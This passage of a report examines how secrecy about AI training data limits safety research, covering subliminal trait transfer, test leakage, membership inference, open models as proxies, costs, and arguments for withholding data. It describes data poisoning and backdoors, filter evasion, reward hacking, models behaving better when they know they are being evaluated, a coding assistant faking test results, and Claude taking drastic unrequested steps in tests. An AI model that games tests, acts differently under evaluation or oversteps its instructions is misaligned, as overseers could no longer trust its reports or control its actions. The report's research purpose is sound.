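for a sample of 10,000, or roughly 1 in 1,500. The auditor would need software that searched the whole corpus, and would also need some idea of what to look for. The experiments in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) and *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) suggest that harmful data can pass screening, so a description of the screen may not settle whether a corpus is safe.

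### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that such text can carry traits that no reader would notice, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

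The original subliminal learning study got the effect reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's online service, and also found it in a small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on open-weight models. It found the effect for more animals than the original study had, but the effect was fragile and did not appear in Llama 3.1.

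LoRA is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. Instead of changing a large table of parameters W₀ directly, the developer leaves it fixed and adds a correction made from two much thinner tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where α controls the size of the correction and r, the rank, is the width of the thin tables. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning changes 16 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 8 changes only 64,000. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed on best at middling ranks, faded when r was very low or very high, and disappeared under full fine-tuning.

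The trait also depended on the instructions that came with the question. In one experiment, wolves appeared in 50.4% of the student model's answers when the question came with the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. Subliminal learning therefore seems less worrying as a way for traits to spread accidentally through AI-generated data, at least in the models studied.

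It is unclear whether this explanation applies to the OpenAI models, where the original effect was most reliable. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether it uses LoRA or at what rank. Anyone can generate the lists of numbers used as training data, but outsiders cannot see the training method. For a released model, they would also want to know which other models wrote its training data, but developers rarely disclose this in detail.

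### When the test is in the training data

Secrecy also makes it harder to interpret the safety tests that companies report. Suppose a share c of the test questions leaked into the corpus. If the model scores p on questions it has never seen and q on the leaked ones, its reported score is

(1 − c)p + cq.

Consider a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The model refuses 60% of requests it has never seen. A fifth of the test leaked along with examples of good refusals, and the model refuses 95% of those requests. The company would report

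0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%,

which makes the model look safer than it is. But if the leaked pages showed other chatbots complying, and the model refused only 30% of those requests, the reported score would be 54%. The same leak can raise or lower a score, depending on what the leaked text says.

A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge suggests that a model could be dangerous. A model that has memorised the answers to a virology test would therefore look more dangerous than one that has not, even if it could not help with a real experiment. Its developer might then restrict useful answers unnecessarily.

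A developer who measures the overlap between its training data and a test can leave out the leaked questions or report them separately from the rest. Outsiders can rarely do this, since none of the releases in Islam and Zaman's audit came with overlap figures for every test. In their study of stories about AI, Tice and colleagues knew which scenarios matched their documents, so readers can see that stories of misbehaving AIs raised bad choices from 45% to 51% on those scenarios and had no effect on the others. If they had kept the documents secret and published only the results for the matching scenarios, the effect would have looked more general than it was.

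A corpus can also affect a test without containing the test's questions. If the corpus describes a safety test, a model trained on it may recognise the situation and behave better than it would in real use. Golechha and colleagues found some signs of this in a misaligned Olmo model, whose misbehaviour fell more when they told it that it was being evaluated than when they told it to act ethically. They tried this on only two models, with small samples, and do not place much confidence in the result.

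### Guessing what a model has read

Researchers sometimes try to work out from a model's answers whether a document was in its training data. They can ask the model to recite the document, but a failure is only weak evidence that the document was absent, since a model may not reproduce everything it trained on.

Another method, called membership inference, measures how well the model predicts the document. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the average error is

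−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. An unusually low error suggests that the model has seen the document before. But the error may also be low because the text is simple or because other websites quote it. To judge what counts as unusual, researchers need similar documents that were definitely not in the corpus, and those are hard to identify when the corpus is secret. They also need the probabilities, which a company may not reveal.

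Even a fairly good detection method would produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test questions leaked, and the method flags 60% of the leaked questions and 10% of the others. It would flag 30 leaked questions and 95 that did not leak, so about three-quarters of the flagged questions would be false alarms. It would also miss 20 of the leaked questions.

Showing that a developer's list of sources is incomplete is even harder. Researchers can look for signs that a model trained on a document the developer names, but as Shen and colleagues point out, they don't know which documents to test for when the list leaves something out. Membership inference can give outsiders a reason to ask questions, but only someone with the corpus can answer them reliably.

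### How far others have repeated the findings

| Finding | What another team needs | Replication so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about AI in training data change a model's choices | The documents and scenarios, which are public | Smaller effect in a private model on similar questions, and no clear effect on agentic tests |
| Comments about values work better from the start of pretraining | The data and models, which are public, plus a lot of computing power | Related work with other texts found that late additions worked nearly as well |
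| Cheating on training tasks leads to wider misalignment | Anthropic's tasks, its models and details of their earlier training | Mixed: clear in one open study, patchy in another and almost absent in a third |
| Inoculation prompting stops misalignment from spreading | The same private materials | Worked in one open study, with no clear benefit in another |
| Narrow fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment | A small public dataset and any model the team can train | Repeated in several model families, with varying strength |
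| A near-constant number of documents can poison a model | An open model and a public corpus | The original team found the same pattern in Pythia and during fine-tuning |
| A particular commercial model has no backdoor | Its whole corpus, and some idea of what to search for | Outsiders cannot confirm this |
| Lists of numbers can pass on traits | For open models, public tools; for OpenAI's, details of its fine-tuning service | Repeated in some open models but not in others |
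| Train-test overlap did not distort a safety score | The corpus, or overlap figures from the developer | Outsiders usually cannot confirm this for closed models |

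## Can models built on public data stand in for private ones?

Researchers who cannot see a company's corpus can study a fully open model instead. But a result from such a model may not hold for Claude or GPT, which had different training data and went through much heavier post-training.

### The main fully open models

EleutherAI set the pattern in 2023 with Pythia, a family of 16 models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how the group trained every model on the same data in the same order, then published the code, the checkpoints and the 825-gibibyte corpus, the Pile. Researchers still use Pythia, but it is weak by current standards. *Introducing Olmicro*, from the Allen Institute for AI, notes that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU.

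Ai2 has released several stronger model families. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with up to 32 billion parameters and calls them competitive with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, neither of which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3 with other models whose parameters are public. An updated version, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 78.1% on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 70.9% for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 of the same size. But on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 57.5% against Qwen's 67.3%, which makes it less useful for studying dangerous knowledge of biology or chemistry.

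Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the Apertus project with the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project trained its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models on 15 trillion tokens of text, then on another 4 trillion and 2 trillion tokens that also included images and audio. Anyone can download all the datasets. The team also publishes the charter of principles it used to shape the models' behaviour.

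Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, publishes its code, data recipe and training logs while a model is still in training. Its largest model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026. It had not yet gone through large-scale post-training, so its final abilities were still unknown.

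| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | EleutherAI | Up to 12 billion | About 300 billion |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Ai2 | 7 and 32 billion | About 6 trillion |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Swiss public institutions | 8 and 70 billion | 19 and 17 trillion |
| Marin Snowball (2026) | Marin project | 67 billion, 2 billion active | 10 trillion |
| Marin 535B (2026) | Marin project | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion |
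| Olmicro (2026) | Ai2 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion |

The chipmaker AMD also releases fully open models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model that comes with its data mixtures, its code and checkpoints from every main stage of training.

Nvidia publishes large parts of its training data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and lists the datasets released with it, including 173 billion tokens of recent code and several collections for post-training. Other developers of large open-weight models publish far less. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest" in the data documentation for Thinking Machines Lab's 975-billion-parameter model, which trained on 45 trillion tokens.

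Developers of fully open models rarely compare them with the best closed ones, but the gap is clearly large. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) estimates that Marin Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Xu and colleagues write that fully open models still trail open-weight ones and that the most capable models are closed.

### What public data makes possible

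The clearest evidence about training data comes from pairs of models that differ in only one part of that data, such as the filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports a comparison of this kind, in which Nvidia added synthetic legal text to the pretraining data of a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano. Average accuracy on a version of LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, rose from 64.6 to 74.7, which means the model made about 29% fewer mistakes.

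Nvidia wrote this text to improve models' legal ability, so a gain on a legal test is not surprising. The reported result also comes from a single experiment. But Nvidia released the datasets, so another team could add them to Olmo's corpus and see whether the gain appears there too. If it didn't, the team could search both corpora for legal material that might explain the difference.

Researchers can also trace a model's output back to its training text. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool takes an answer from one of Ai2's models and, within a few seconds, finds passages in it that also appear word for word in the training data. A match doesn't prove that the model learned the passage from that document, since the same claim may appear elsewhere in the training data in other words. To find out, researchers would have to remove the document and retrain the model.

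The same kind of search can find test questions in a corpus. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin searched its training data for runs of 13 words that also appeared in benchmarks. After removing duplicates, the team discarded every document with a match, which removed 13.66 billion of about 23.1 trillion tokens, or about 0.06%. Researchers could run the same search for the questions in a safety test, although it would miss paraphrases and translations.

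Other studies count words instead of looking for a source. Yuan He, formerly of the University of Oxford, used Olmo's data to study why models recognise some facts better than logically equivalent ones. His team linked the difference to how often the people and things involved appear in the pretraining data. He says in Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) that Olmo "uniquely enabled" the work because it is fully open.

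Checkpoints let researchers change the data partway through training. The Pythia team took late checkpoints of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced masculine pronouns in the training text with feminine ones, and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training. On a standard test of gender stereotyping, bias fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models.

Researchers can also use checkpoints to see when a model learns something. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses checkpoints from Pythia and OLMo 2 to study the layer that turns a model's internal activity into predicted words. The researchers also trained models with 31 million parameters on the Pile for a more controlled comparison. Ai2's new Olmicro family should make such work easier because it includes 1,707 checkpoints across five models that share a training recipe.

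### Does an effect last as models grow?

Researchers can use small models to predict some properties of large ones accurately. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that formulas fitted to Marin's earlier models predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. Ai2 fitted a trend to the four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the largest one's average benchmark score, 56.5, to within 0.3 points.

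These forecasts assume that the recipe stays roughly the same as the model grows. A paired experiment measures what happens when the recipe changes. For models with N parameters, the effect of an ingredient is

Δ(N) = S₁(N) − S₀(N),

where S₁ is the score of the model trained with the ingredient and S₀ the score of the one trained without it. A developer may be able to forecast S₁ almost perfectly and still not know whether Δ will grow, shrink or change sign.

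Ai2 tested this more directly in a 2025 project called DataDecide, which trained models on 25 corpora that differed in their sources and filters. The researchers compared the corpora in pairs, using models with 150 million parameters. In about 80% of pairs, the corpus that did better at that size also did better at one billion parameters. The small-model results were wrong for the other 20%, even though the larger models were less than seven times the size.

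DataDecide measured general ability. For effects closer to safety, the evidence comes from a handful of separate experiments:

| Change to the data | Sizes compared | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Removing medical text token by token | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Effect grew |
| Removing viral proteins | 8 million to 3 billion | Effect grew |
| Adding about 250 poisoned documents | 600 million to 13 billion | Attack still worked |
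| Changing pronouns late in training | 70 million to 6.9 billion | Effect lasted, and was clearest in larger models |
| Adding comments about values from the start instead of late | Two sizes, up to 3 billion | Advantage rose from 4 to 19 points |
| Filtering web pages for quality | 15 million to more than 330 million | Advantage reversed with enough training |
| Adding stories about well-behaved AIs | 6.9 billion, then OpenAI's private model | Smaller effect, and none clear on agentic tasks |

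The first four rows are encouraging for researchers who rely on small models. The reversal for quality filters is a warning, because anyone who stopped at 15 million parameters would have drawn the wrong conclusion about larger models trained for longer. The last row is harder to interpret because OpenAI's model differed from the public one in more than size.

None of the controlled comparisons in the table includes a model larger than 13 billion parameters. A steady trend across several sizes is better evidence than a single pair, but researchers still have to extrapolate a long way to the leading models.

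Small models can also fail to show an effect at all. Ettinger and colleagues found that small models may score no better than chance on some tasks, and that the differences between them can be hard to distinguish from noise. A weapons filter might appear to do nothing in such a model because even the unfiltered version had learned too little for filtering to make a difference. Ettinger and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using measures that respond earlier in training, combining related tests, and adding questions to noisy tests.

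### Ways in which open models differ

Models built on public data probably differ most from private ones in their post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) includes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. Between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%, while post-training's rises from 5% to 55%. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a grader rewards success.

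By this estimate, the two companies now use about eight times as much computing power for post-training as for pretraining. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of pretraining and nine of post-training, which is about a fifth as long. The comparison is rough because the SemiAnalysis figures for recent quarters are projections, but behaviour that appears only after very long reinforcement learning could easily be missing from Olmo.

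Public data for reinforcement learning is also scarce. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) explains that pretraining needs documents, which people have published for decades, whereas reinforcement learning needs tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly. Each task must include a working environment, tools, a goal and a grader.

Hall's example is SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks. Its creators started with about 90,000 proposed changes to public software projects and kept 2,294 as usable tasks, or about one in 40. OpenAI paid programmers to review 1,699 of these tasks, and the programmers flagged more than two-thirds for removal. The company kept 500, and a later audit found that about a sixth of those were faulty. The results of a reward hacking study depend heavily on its graders, so a study using poor public tasks could reach a different result from one using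 a company's private tasks.

Tool use makes these tasks longer and more expensive. Lambert cites figures from a Microsoft training run in which the median software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with seven minutes and one turn for mathematics and science. An open model trained mainly on short problems has had little chance to learn how to cheat, or hide its cheating, over hundreds of steps.

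Even a fully open corpus may contain synthetic text written by a model whose own training data is secret. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) itemises the model's first training phase, which has about 23 trillion tokens. The second phase uses two Nvidia code collections, which supply about 588 billion tokens of synthetic text and 305 billion of ordinary code.

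*EngGPT2* (2026) notes that Nvidia used Qwen and DeepSeek models to write another of its popular datasets. Researchers can read the whole dataset, but they cannot examine the data those models were trained on. If traits can pass between models through innocent-looking text, as in the experiments with lists of numbers, reading the dataset may not reveal them.

Unknown data filters are the hardest difference to imitate. If a company removed most writing about deceptive AI from its corpus, a model trained on ordinary web text would be a poor guide to the company's model. Researchers can train open models with several plausible filters and check whether their conclusion changes. If it doesn't, they can be more confident that it applies to the private model, although the developer may have used a filter they did not consider.

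Repeating a result in several open models provides less independent evidence than it seems. Marin's corpus combines 152 open datasets, but Held reports that most of the tokens come from a few organisations, including Ai2, Nvidia and Hugging Face. Many of these datasets derive from the same web crawls. Two open models may therefore produce the same result because they were trained on many of the same pages.

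Exact replication can also fail for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Marin downloads datasets from their creators and does not republish them, so anything a creator withdraws disappears from later versions of the corpus. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) adds that large training runs are not deterministic. Repeating a run on the same data would produce slightly different parameters, so it could not prove that the published model came from the published corpus.

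### What a paired experiment costs

Ettinger and colleagues give enough detail to price the pretraining of Olmo 3's larger model. The first 9.5 days used 512 chips and the next 35 days used 1,024, which makes

(512 × 9.5 × 24) + (1,024 × 35 × 24) ≈ 977,000 chip-hours.

At their price of $2 per chip-hour, one model costs about $1.95 million and a pair costs $3.9 million.

The cost of training a smaller model can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is computation, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, needs about 2.2% as much computation as Olmo 3, or 21,000 chip-hours. This estimate seems sound, since Tice and colleagues reported about 20,000 chip-hours for their runs of this size. At $2 per chip-hour, each model would cost $42,000. Using Olmo 3's average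 cost per operation gives a higher figure, about $60,000, because it is calculated from a budget that also covers post-training.

A single pair cannot separate the effect of the data from the randomness of training. If repeated runs on identical data give scores with standard deviation σ, and researchers train r models of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

σ√(2/r).

Training three models of each kind instead of one reduces the error by about 42% and triples the cost.

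| | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 32 billion parameters, 5.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours per model | 21,000 | 977,000 |
| One pair | $84,000 | $3.9 million |
| Three models of each kind | $253,000 | $11.7 million |

A pair of models the size of Marin's largest would cost roughly $9 million at the same price per operation, counting only active parameters. These figures cover only the chips, not salaries, failed runs or testing.

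Researchers can save a great deal of money by starting from a checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of specialised data after the main pretraining, using 512 chips for about a day and a half. Two such runs with different data would cost about $74,000, less than 2% of the cost of training two models from scratch. This approach would suit a study of documents added late in training, but it could not show the effect of including them from the start.

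Very small models are cheaper still. Ai2 says pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on eight of Nvidia's newer chips. Even at $10 per chip-hour, pretraining a pair of models would cost less than $4,000, which many university groups could afford.

### Money and secrecy are separate barriers

Researchers with a published data recipe would still need money for the training run. The largest open projects depend on donations and public money. Ai2 received $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build open models for science, enough for about 39 pairs at Olmo 3's size if it spent the money on nothing else. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive provided chips for Marin's largest run, according to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) by Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's engineers.

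A team that follows a published recipe can skip much of the experimentation that comes before a final training run. Ai2 estimates that this exploratory work makes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. At that share, a final run costing $1.95 million would come after about $8.9 million of exploration. But researchers already get most of this saving from Olmo or Marin, and they need a private recipe only when their question is about the company that uses it.

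Researchers cannot answer that kind of question with money alone. The UK's AI Security Institute had staff and computing power, but it could not closely repeat Anthropic's reward-hacking study without the company's models and tasks. A government could pay for a hundred pairs of open models and still not know whether a filter explains Claude's score on a weapons test.

A company could often check cheaply whether a public experiment's result depends on the public corpus by repeating the experiment on its own data. It could train two 6.9-billion-parameter models on samples of its private corpus, one with the documents that the experiment added or removed and one without them, and publish the difference in results. The test would cost about $84,000, and the company would not have to release any of its training text.

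## Does keeping training data secret make anyone safer?

OpenAI said in 2023 that it was withholding details of GPT-4 partly for safety reasons, and Google has argued that details about training data could help someone poison it. Publishing a weapons filter would also reveal what a company considers dangerous, publishing a data recipe could help less careful developers catch up, and releasing a corpus could spread private or illegal material. These arguments concern different information, so a good reason to withhold training documents may not justify withholding a filter's error rate.

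### How openness affects security

In October 2026, Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich reviewed what other studies had found about the security of open models. They ran no experiments of their own. They considered four possible attackers: a user who wants harmful answers, an outsider who plants bad data or passes off an altered model as the original, a dishonest employee, and a dishonest developer. They asked what changes when a developer publishes a model's parameters, its data or its training code.

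Attackers gain more from a model's parameters than from its training data or code. Anyone who has the parameters can cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot monitor or recall that copy. The data and code can also help attackers, but there is less evidence for this.

People who favour open models often compare them to open-source software, which many programmers can check for flaws. Zingg and colleagues think the comparison is misleading. A programmer can often fix a flaw in software by changing a few lines, whereas a developer may have to retrain a model to reliably remove a flaw, and attackers can keep using the old copy. The benefit of openness is uncertain even for software. They cite a study that found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of their flaws.

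They do not estimate how much each kind of openness adds to the risk, and they call for research that would. They also found no notable model with private parameters and public data, the combination Anthropic or OpenAI would create by publishing a training corpus. Nearly all experience with open data therefore comes from models whose parameters are also public.

Once a model's parameters are public, attackers already have what helps them most, so hiding its data usually adds little protection. A company that keeps the parameters private can describe its data and still monitor users and block harmful answers. Zingg and colleagues nevertheless suggest that some developers might do best to release a model's parameters without its data, partly because published data makes lawsuits easier. But that is mainly a risk to the developer and its users.

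### Would a published corpus help attackers?

An attacker who could read the whole corpus might see where a model's safety training was thin. This would save them some effort, but Zingg and colleagues note that attacks that need no inside knowledge already succeed in many cases. A short summary of the data would help an attacker much less than the full corpus.

An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning how big a training corpus is. To poison a model, an attacker has to get text into the corpus before the developer collects it, and Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough at every size they tested. Knowing the size in advance would be useful if the attack required a fixed share of the corpus. At 0.1%, for example, a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would require about 3.9 million documents.

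A list of websites is more useful to an attacker because it shows where the developer collects text. Google's concern is partly valid here, and it applies to the European summaries, which must name the most heavily used domains. But many of those sites are easy to guess, and the list describes text the company has already collected. A regulator could remove much of the risk by letting developers leave out small sites that strangers can edit.

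Other attackers try to make a model output private text from its training data. Hiding the corpus does not fully prevent this, since researchers have extracted training text from closed models with prompts alone. An attacker might learn from a summary that the data includes users' conversations, but several companies already disclose this in their system cards.

Secrecy also hinders people who work on defence. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on common mistakes in security research, warns that overlap between training and test data can distort their results. For example, a model that seems good at finding software flaws may have seen the corrected code on GitHub.

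### What does a published filter reveal?

The most dangerous part of a weapons filter is probably the set of documents it removed. Anyone could reconstruct that set for *Deep Ignorance*, because its filter and original corpus are public, but it would be a poor guide to dangerous material because it is so large and imprecise. The blocklist caught more than 30 million pretraining documents, and in the final training stage the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. A more precise filter would produce a shorter, more useful list, so developers would have more reason to protect that filter.

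Someone who knows exactly how a filter works can write poisoned text that gets past it, according to studies that Zingg and colleagues cite. They find this especially worrying because filtering is one of the few safeguards that still works after a developer releases a model's parameters. Keeping a filter's exact rules secret may therefore give real protection for open-weight models.

This concern applies more to filters that look for poisoned text than to filters for weapons knowledge. A weapons filter mostly has to catch pages whose authors are not trying to evade it, such as a lecturer's notes on how a virus spreads. Those notes will contain the same words whether or not the filter is public.

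Publishing how much text a filter removed or how often it failed creates none of these dangers. An attacker might infer from a high error rate that the model knows something about weapons, but could learn more by asking the model. A general definition of hazardous text would also be fairly safe to publish, but one that named particular methods would not.

### Would openness speed up a race?

Anthropic limits Claude Fable 5's help with pretraining pipelines because other developers may lack its safeguards. That reason also supports keeping a data recipe secret. A careless developer with a better recipe could build a dangerous model sooner, and more careful companies might cut their own testing short to stay ahead.

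The commercial comparison between FLUX and DCLM gives a rough idea of how much sooner. FLUX reached the same score with 34.4% less computing power, which is like having

1 / (1 − 0.344) ≈ 1.52

times as much. For a developer that doubled its computing power every year, this would be worth

log₂ 1.52 ≈ 0.61 years,

or about seven months. For one that quadrupled it every year, the gain would be less than four months.

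This gain would apply only to pretraining, and only for a developer still using DCLM's data. But a leading company's private recipe may be much better than FLUX, and a few months could matter in a close race, so this is a reasonable argument for withholding current recipes. It is a much weaker argument for withholding old ones, and it does not apply to withholding a safety filter's error rate.

Some research improves both safety and capability, which makes it harder to decide what to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post by a participant in a training programme for AI safety researchers, gives the example of training models on human ratings. Researchers developed the method to make models behave as people want, but it also made chatbots commercially successful, which encouraged more work on capability.

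### Private and illegal material

Privacy is a good reason not to release some raw data. A corpus may include addresses, medical details and conversations with chatbots. Software can remove much of this, but it makes mistakes, and a developer can't take back a document once others have downloaded it. The harm is smaller for web pages that anyone could already read, although a released corpus preserves pages that their authors later deleted. A developer could publish URLs instead of the pages, but those pages may change or disappear.

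Illegal images are a more serious problem. In 2023 David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of image links. Its creators took it offline, but people who had already downloaded it still had the links. Thiel could find them because the dataset was public.

Amazon found child sex abuse images in its private training data and reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg report from January. The centre received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 a year earlier, and the vast majority came from Amazon. It said it could not act on Amazon's reports because they contained almost nothing about where the images came from. Other companies sent far fewer reports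 but gave usable details.

Most of Amazon's reports were wrong. In an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) wrote that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 items it had flagged as abuse material. It withdrew the other 99.6% and gave the centre web addresses for confirmed items where it had them.

Those 4,376 items are a strong reason not to release an uncleaned crawl. Amazon's software could find only images already in a database of known material, so even a cleaned corpus might contain others. But the case also shows that poor information about sources can do harm. In January Amazon blamed its lack of detail on how it had obtained the data, not on trade secrecy. A company that recorded where each file came from could tell investigators without publishing the file or its address.

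### When companies withhold safety research

A company can also make the public less safe by keeping a safety finding to itself. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this "safety hoarding" and suggests several commercial motives. A company that can stop its models from cheating on tasks has a more useful product than its rivals. A company that expects stricter laws may want to be the first to comply. A company may also keep quiet about a safety method it considers too expensive to use, or about a problem it cannot solve, because publishing either would invite criticism.

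The post also gives more innocent explanations, which its author thinks probably account for most unpublished safety work. Papers take a long time to write, and small engineering improvements may not seem worth the effort. Some findings should stay private, such as a working way around a released model's safeguards. A model might also learn bad behaviour from published descriptions of it. The experiments with stories about AI partly support this worry.

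The evidence about motives comes mainly from a few current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it had published most of its work on existential risks. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback against publishing research that drew attention to those risks. An Anthropic researcher said that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but had to weigh the effort. These accounts could all be accurate, because they concern different teams and kinds of research.

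There is more direct evidence of commercial caution at Google DeepMind. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers (cited in Fortune, 2026, and summarised in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). Former researchers said that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Some of this research may not have concerned safety. Fortune also cites researchers who think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists, which would be bad for business.

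*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six US universities. It found some evidence that the companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. This is weak evidence that companies are withholding safety research, because the count covers all generative AI research and DeepMind was also putting more effort into products. Over the whole period, 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. But the companies' papers averaged about 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities', so other researchers could lose a lot if companies withheld even a few important results.

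Companies sometimes publish unflattering findings. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six incidents of concerning behaviour by its models under a new reporting framework. Anthropic published inoculation prompting, which could help any rival whose models cheat in training. It also reported that Claude sometimes took drastic steps in tests, such as emailing the police about a user's wrongdoing. A reader of the forum post complained that journalists then vilified Anthropic for being open. If journalists do respond to openness this way, other companies have a reason to disclose less.

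Another reader doubted that companies gain much by keeping methods that prevent catastrophes secret. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe, so no single customer has much reason to pay extra for it. On this view, companies are more likely to keep secret the methods that prevent everyday failures, such as a coding assistant faking its test results. But the two kinds of methods overlap, because one that stops a model from cheating might also make it less dangerous.

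Outsiders often cannot tell why a company withheld information. Anthropic changed its mind about data filtering but left out the figures behind the change. It may have wanted to protect its methods, or nobody may have had time to write a paper.

### Crash data from self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars face a similar choice about whether to share records of crashes and near-crashes. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who worked with this data at such companies. They said that sharing it could reveal how their company defined safety and designed its systems, where its cars failed, and who might be legally responsible. They agreed that road safety was a public good, but they saw their own safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

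They did not regard privacy as a major obstacle. Most already blurred people's faces, and Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that privacy may sometimes be an excuse. AI companies have a harder problem, because removing personal details from billions of documents is more difficult than blurring faces. But privacy cannot explain why they withhold figures that contain no personal information.

Laws in the United States and Europe require some reports about self-driving cars, but these often give little more than the month of a crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt. Researchers need more than that to work out what went wrong. The training-data summaries in California and the EU are similarly short on detail.

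The comparison with car makers has limits. Every crash record describes a failure or a near miss, but most of a training corpus has nothing to do with safety. The closest equivalent in AI would be a company's records of hazardous documents that its filter missed. Car makers must also satisfy regulators before putting driverless cars on the road, so safety knowledge is worth more commercially to them than to AI developers. AI developers may have a weaker incentive to keep it secret now, but that incentive could grow as laws tighten. 12 interviews also cannot show how common these attitudes are, even among car makers.

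### What could developers publish safely?

Sandhaus and colleagues recommend separating knowledge essential for safety from details that mainly give a company an advantage. The table below applies this idea to training data. It rates harm to the public, including any effect on a race between developers, but not lost profits or lawsuits. The ratings are rough judgements because researchers have not measured most of these harms.

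| Information | Harm from publishing it | Value to safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Broad sources and collection dates | Very low | Low |
| Largest websites in the corpus | Low, though it could guide someone planting text | Moderate, for building a similar corpus |
| Current data mixture | Low to moderate, because it could speed up other developers | High, for repeating a study |
| Amount of text a weapons filter removed, and its error rate | Very low | High |
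| Scores of matching models trained with and without the filter | Very low | High |
| Overlap between the corpus and safety tests | Very low | High |
| General definition of hazardous text | Low | High |
| Exact filter rules, term lists or classifier | Moderate to high, because they could help someone evade the filter | High, for finding its mistakes |
| Documents removed as hazardous | High | High, for the same reason |
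| Users' conversations and other private records | High | Moderate, mainly for studying post-training |
| Full text of public web pages | High before cleaning, moderate afterwards | Very high |
| Safety methods that failed, and unsolved problems | Usually low, but high if they would help someone misuse a model | High |

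## Could researchers inspect the data without making it public?

Publishing some of what safety researchers most want to see, such as a filter's exact rules and the documents it removed, could do harm. A developer could instead show this material to a few people in confidence, answer questions about it, or run tests on it for others. Companies and outsiders have tried several such arrangements, though rarely for training data. Their value depends on whether the inspector is independent of the company, whether someone else could repeat the check, and whether an unfavourable result would become public.

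### Questions about single documents

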